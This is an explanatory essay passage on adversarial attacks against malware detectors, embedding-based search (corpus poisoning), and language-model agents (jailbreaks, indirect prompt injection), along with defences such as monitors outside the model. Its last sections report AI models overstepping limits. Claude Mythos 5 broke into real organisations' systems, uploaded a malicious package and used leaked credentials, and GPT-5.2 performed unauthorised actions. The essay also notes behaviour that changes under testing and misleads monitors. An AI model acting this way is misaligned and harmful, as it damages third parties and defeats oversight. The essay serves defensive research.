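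GreedyBlock, the last row of the table, is the 2024 paper's own method. It overwrites a few blocks of bytes in some of the training files with the values that mislead the network most, even if the files no longer run. It also hides random parts of the input during training so that the network learns not to depend on a handful of bytes. The defender can use broken files for training because the detector only reads them and nobody will execute them. Testing still requires attacks that keep the program working, because an impossible attack would give a misleading score.

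The score of 83 per cent is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the best of 375 trained versions by attacking them all with the same 100 malicious programs used to calculate the score. The score also covers only three kinds of attack. Testing so many models took several months. The group found that measurements that took little computation, including the success of the quick appending attack, predicted a model's robustness well (a correlation of at least 0.9), and proposed using them to decide which models to test fully.

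### Feasibility and cost beyond malware

Working out by hand which changes are possible takes expertise that a tester may lack for a new kind of data. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which Sharif co-wrote, tried to automate this for models that read tables, such as a phishing detector that receives a list of facts about a web page. An attack that treats the facts as independent numbers might propose an impossible page, on which every link is empty and a fifth of the links lead to other sites. CaFA extracts rules from existing data and searches for changes that obey them. It also keeps the attacker's effort low, as measured by the number of facts she must alter and the largest alteration as a share of that fact's normal range. Earlier researchers had reported that attacks obeying a simpler set of rules succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, and concluded that the rules themselves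 protected a model. With the same kind of rules, CaFA succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time on phishing data. When the team used CaFA's output to edit 11 real phishing pages, they could make the changes and evade their own detector in up to about 55 per cent of cases. Altering as few facts as possible helped in that trial, but the extracted rules did not, because they missed subtle dependencies between kinds of link.

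### Must the attacker know the model?

Most of these success rates assume a white-box attacker, which fits Sharif's call for the strongest possible test but conflicts with his call for realistic limits on the attacker. A malware author is unlikely to have the weights of a commercial detector, and critics object that real attackers seldom compute gradients. The VirusTotal figures partly support the critics, since blind rewriting accounted for more than half of the effect.

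The usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, and Ben-Tov and colleagues similarly justify their white-box attacker as the worst case. But the principle is about what the attacker knows, and gives no reason to assume that she can make a corrupted program run. Most of the tension goes away once a tester treats limits on the attacker's knowledge separately from limits on what she can change. Processors and web browsers restrict the changes every attacker can make, while limits on knowledge last only until somebody leaks the model or the attacker trains a good enough substitute. The VirusTotal experiment used a substitute, and its attack worked on products whose internals the team had never seen.

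Keeping the model's details secret still gave some protection, but how much depended on the model. With full (white-box) knowledge, displacement got all 100 programs past both MalConv and Endgame in at least one of ten tries. With access only to the probability score and three tries, it got 95 past MalConv and 59 past Endgame. A white-box result is therefore an upper limit on what such an attack can do, and a company that used it to forecast how much malware will get through would badly overestimate the amount.

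The detector is also only one part of most products, so an attacker who fools it may still have to get past tools that watch what the program does. Even without an attacker, raw-byte networks struggle with long sequences, according to Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026), who call them promising but limited.

Whether a company should defend against white-box attacks depends on how much more ordinary malware it would miss and how much computing the defence needs. Training on all three attacks in 2023 raised the number of ordinary malicious files that went undetected from about 40 to about 90 in every 1,000. If few attackers compute gradients, that loss outweighs the added protection. GreedyBlock kept the figure at about 40 on the same collection of files, so a company that can spare eleven days of computing would lose little by using it, even if the critics are right about how attackers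 behave.

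## Language models: what the view implies for aligned systems

A malware author has to keep her program running, but someone who wants to manipulate a search engine only has to write something. Website owners have long stuffed pages with keywords to raise their ranking. Newer search systems make this harder because they match texts by meaning. An embedding model, a type of neural network, converts every passage in the collection into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and does the same for the user's query. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a query about doctors for children can find a page on paediatrics that shares none of its words. Many systems score a passage p against a query q by the dot product of their vectors,

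$$s(q,p)=\sum_i E(q)_i\,E(p)_i$$

and return the passages with the highest scores.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, studied corpus poisoning, which means adding texts to a searchable collection so that a search system returns them. Their attacker can add a handful of texts, as anyone can on Wikipedia or Reddit. She cannot change the model, read the rest of the collection or control what users type. She does know the model's weights, an assumption the authors defend on the ground that many search tools use models anyone can download. Each planted text opens with the message she wants people to see, and an optimisation procedure called GASLITE chooses the words that follow. Because she usually cannot know the exact queries, she gathers a sample Q of likely ones and looks for the text whose vector best matches their average:

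$$\max_p \; \Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)\cdot E(p)$$

The main tests covered nine popular embedding models and a collection of 8.8 million passages. The researchers measured success by appeared@10, the share of queries that return at least one planted text in the top ten results. Except where the attacker knew the exact query, they counted only queries she had not seen.

| What the attacker knows | Texts added | Queries with a planted text in the top ten |
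|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine models, always in first place |
| The topic, such as Harry Potter | 10 | More than 50% on average, on six of the nine models |
| Almost nothing | 100 | 5% to 20% on most models |

Ten texts in 8.8 million is about one in 880,000. In the one-query test, the same message without the optimised words never reached the top ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated what a perfect attack of this kind would achieve by placing vectors directly at the best points, without finding texts to match them. GASLITE achieved most of what this perfect attack did. The comparison matters because a weak attack can make a model look robust, as the malware tests showed.

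The models differed widely in how vulnerable they were to attack. With one called Contriever, a single planted text reached the top ten results for every query on its topic. Earlier researchers had often tested their attacks on Contriever, so their results were a poor guide to other models.

The scoring rule is part of the explanation. A passage's dot product with a query depends on the length of its vector as well as its direction. For a query at (1, 0), a passage at (1, 0) points in exactly the right direction and scores 1, but a passage at (3, 4) scores 3. Cosine similarity, the other common rule, ignores length and gives these passages 1 and 0.6. Models that use the dot product were more vulnerable, and the texts planted in them had unusually long vectors. Among the models that use cosine similarity, the more vulnerable ones tended to place all texts in one region of the space, where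 a single planted text can lie close to many queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif report these as correlations and leave the causes to later work.

Defenders can also detect the attack by its long vectors. One filter discarded any passage whose vector was longer than that of every legitimate passage. A version of the attack adapted to this filter reached the top ten for only 9.6 per cent of queries. The researchers count that as a way round the defence, since earlier attacks had almost no success against it, but from a defender's standpoint the filter worked well. A filter for unnatural prose was less effective, because versions of the attack that produced more fluent text kept most of their success.

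### When a language model reads the results

Manipulated search results are harder to notice when no person looks at them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif set up OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, with the seven Harry Potter books as its collection, and added ten texts hostile to Harry that they had made for the earlier tests. The application cut the books into chunks, often joining a planted text to part of the story, but it still retrieved planted texts for 13 of 20 questions about Harry, and seven of the answers turned negative. Without the optimised words, it retrieved the hostile message for only one question. Twenty questions about one character cannot show how common such attacks would be, but the researchers had made the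 texts without using the books or the questions.

Those texts contained only an opinion. A planted text can also contain hidden instructions meant to make the language model reading it act against its user's wishes, an attack called prompt injection. The possible damage is greater when the model runs an agent, a program that can send email, edit code or spend money.

Safety training only partly protects language models against attacks. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that a common family of attacks defeats this training through a shallow mechanism. Suppressing that mechanism at least halved the attacks' success with little loss of the models' usefulness.

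### An inference about alignment

These security papers do not offer a general account of how to align AI, but a reader may draw an inference from them about aligned systems, meaning AI systems trained to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Detectors that were highly accurate on ordinary malware could still be fooled by rewritten files. Likewise, an aligned system that behaves well on ordinary inputs may still behave badly under attack.

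If that is right, anyone who claims that a system is aligned should say which attackers it stays aligned against, for example a stranger who can email an agent but cannot see its instructions. The tests should include adaptive attacks on the training and filters the developer relies on. Because some attacks will probably still succeed, the developer should also limit what the model can access.

The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect. A lion in an altered photograph is still a lion, so the correct label does not change. But an agent should often change its plans because of what an email says, which makes failures harder to define and therefore to count.

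### Prompt injection in 2026

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. Every model failed at times, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

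The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones would therefore overestimate its resistance to attack. The replay also showed progress, as 16 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

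These rates depend heavily on the attacker. Competitors could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn to succeed, and many were not experts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which an automated attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. A low success rate per email is therefore little deterrent to an attacker who can send a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time, so some tasks presumably resist attack much better than others.

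#### Enforcing security outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers should stop relying on the model to refuse. They compare prompt injection to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers dealt with this by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. A language model has no such separation, since it receives its instructions and the text it reads as one stream of words. Other researchers attacked twelve defences that work on or inside the model. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the researchers broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

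The alternative is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes against a fixed policy. Even if an injected instruction fools the model, the program can block the payment. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, on an agent built on a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written to get round Progent did no better, at 2.6 per cent.

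This evidence is encouraging but thin. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, which may mean it was a poor attack. In one of the three applications, no attack worked even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. The authors, who work for a company that builds tools of this kind, acknowledge that a better attack might succeed. The defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

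*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. A persistent attacker eventually defeated every combination of defences that relied on the model, while a monitor that tied permissions to the current task blocked all severe actions. The result for the model-based defences follows largely from the paper's assumption about how quickly repeated attacks weaken them, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. A more practical finding is that human approval without a monitor behind it failed when the attacker flooded the approvers with requests, unless a fixed rule capped the number of requests.

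Checks on actions also fail to prevent some harms. If a poisoned document leads a model to write a misleading summary, as in the Harry Potter test, the monitor has nothing to block because the agent has taken no forbidden action.

#### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) illustrate a deeper difficulty in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* with an email whose sender requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the statement is true but not if an attacker invented it. A defence that makes the agent ignore every such statement will also block the request when it is honest.

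Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one an attack. Whatever its policy, the agent must act with the same probability a in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability a and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − a, and

$$a + (1-a) = 1$$

Making the agent more cautious only trades one error for the other. To avoid both, the agent needs a way to tell the situations apart, such as a digital signature or a question to the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check. But they argue that such pairs will become more common as agents act with less supervision.

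Their experiments are stronger evidence about present systems than about permanent limits. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised message in under 1 per cent of cases when the researchers used a fixed set of emails. An automated attacker that could revise its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each. In another test, a model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection sent unauthorised replies 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for the same model without that training.

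The evidence broadly supports the inference from security, especially the need to test with adaptive attacks. It gives less support to the hope that security outside the model will be enough, because an outside program can't verify the department head's approval either unless someone gives it access to the records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest combining the two, so that the model judges what the context calls for and a separate layer checks claims against reliable sources. A developer can also limit how much anyone can pay out without a second check, as employers do with staff who might be deceived.

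In one of their experiments, which involved no attack or deception, a colleague's email asked an assistant to do two things, only one of which the user had authorised. GPT-5.2 did the unauthorised one as well in 65 per cent of cases. When the user had explicitly ruled it out, GPT-5.2 still did it in 12 per cent of cases.

### When the model's own conduct is the problem

Sharif's threat models assume an attacker who wants the system to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents that involved no such attacker. The company was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

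In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were not.

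In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let them continue, and to their recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything or had a goal beyond the exercise.

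Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain these results.

A security engineer could reply that treating the model as the attacker is only a small change to the threat model, since companies already plan for careless or dishonest employees. This approach works well for limits on access. A rule against uploading to public repositories has the same effect whether a stranger's instruction or the model's own reasoning led to the upload, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

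It works less well for testing. Mythos 5 had no goal beyond what its testers had asked for, so a tester looking for a hostile goal would have found none. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. An ordinary mistake produced that situation without any attacker.

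Language models also differ from the systems Sharif attacked in that they may behave differently if they think they are being tested. A malware detector gives a file the same verdict either way. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for the real world.

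A model's reasoning can also mislead the systems that supervise it. Monitors that read models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in tests. The company argues that models should still behave well when other safeguards fail.

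In October 2026, 420 scientists called for both better alignment and stronger containment in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They observed that one can read such incidents as evidence that alignment matters or as lapses in standard security practice. The letter recommends that organisations keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default, and that an international body set standards and record containment failures. Sharif's doctoral advisers, Lujo Bauer and Nicolas Christin, signed it.

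Disconnecting a model works better for a dangerous test than for an email assistant, which is useless offline. For models that need a connection, the signatories want the range of permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict what the model will do, and they call finding that balance "a significant challenge". Anthropic did not foresee what Mythos 5 would do, which is a reason to keep the range narrow.
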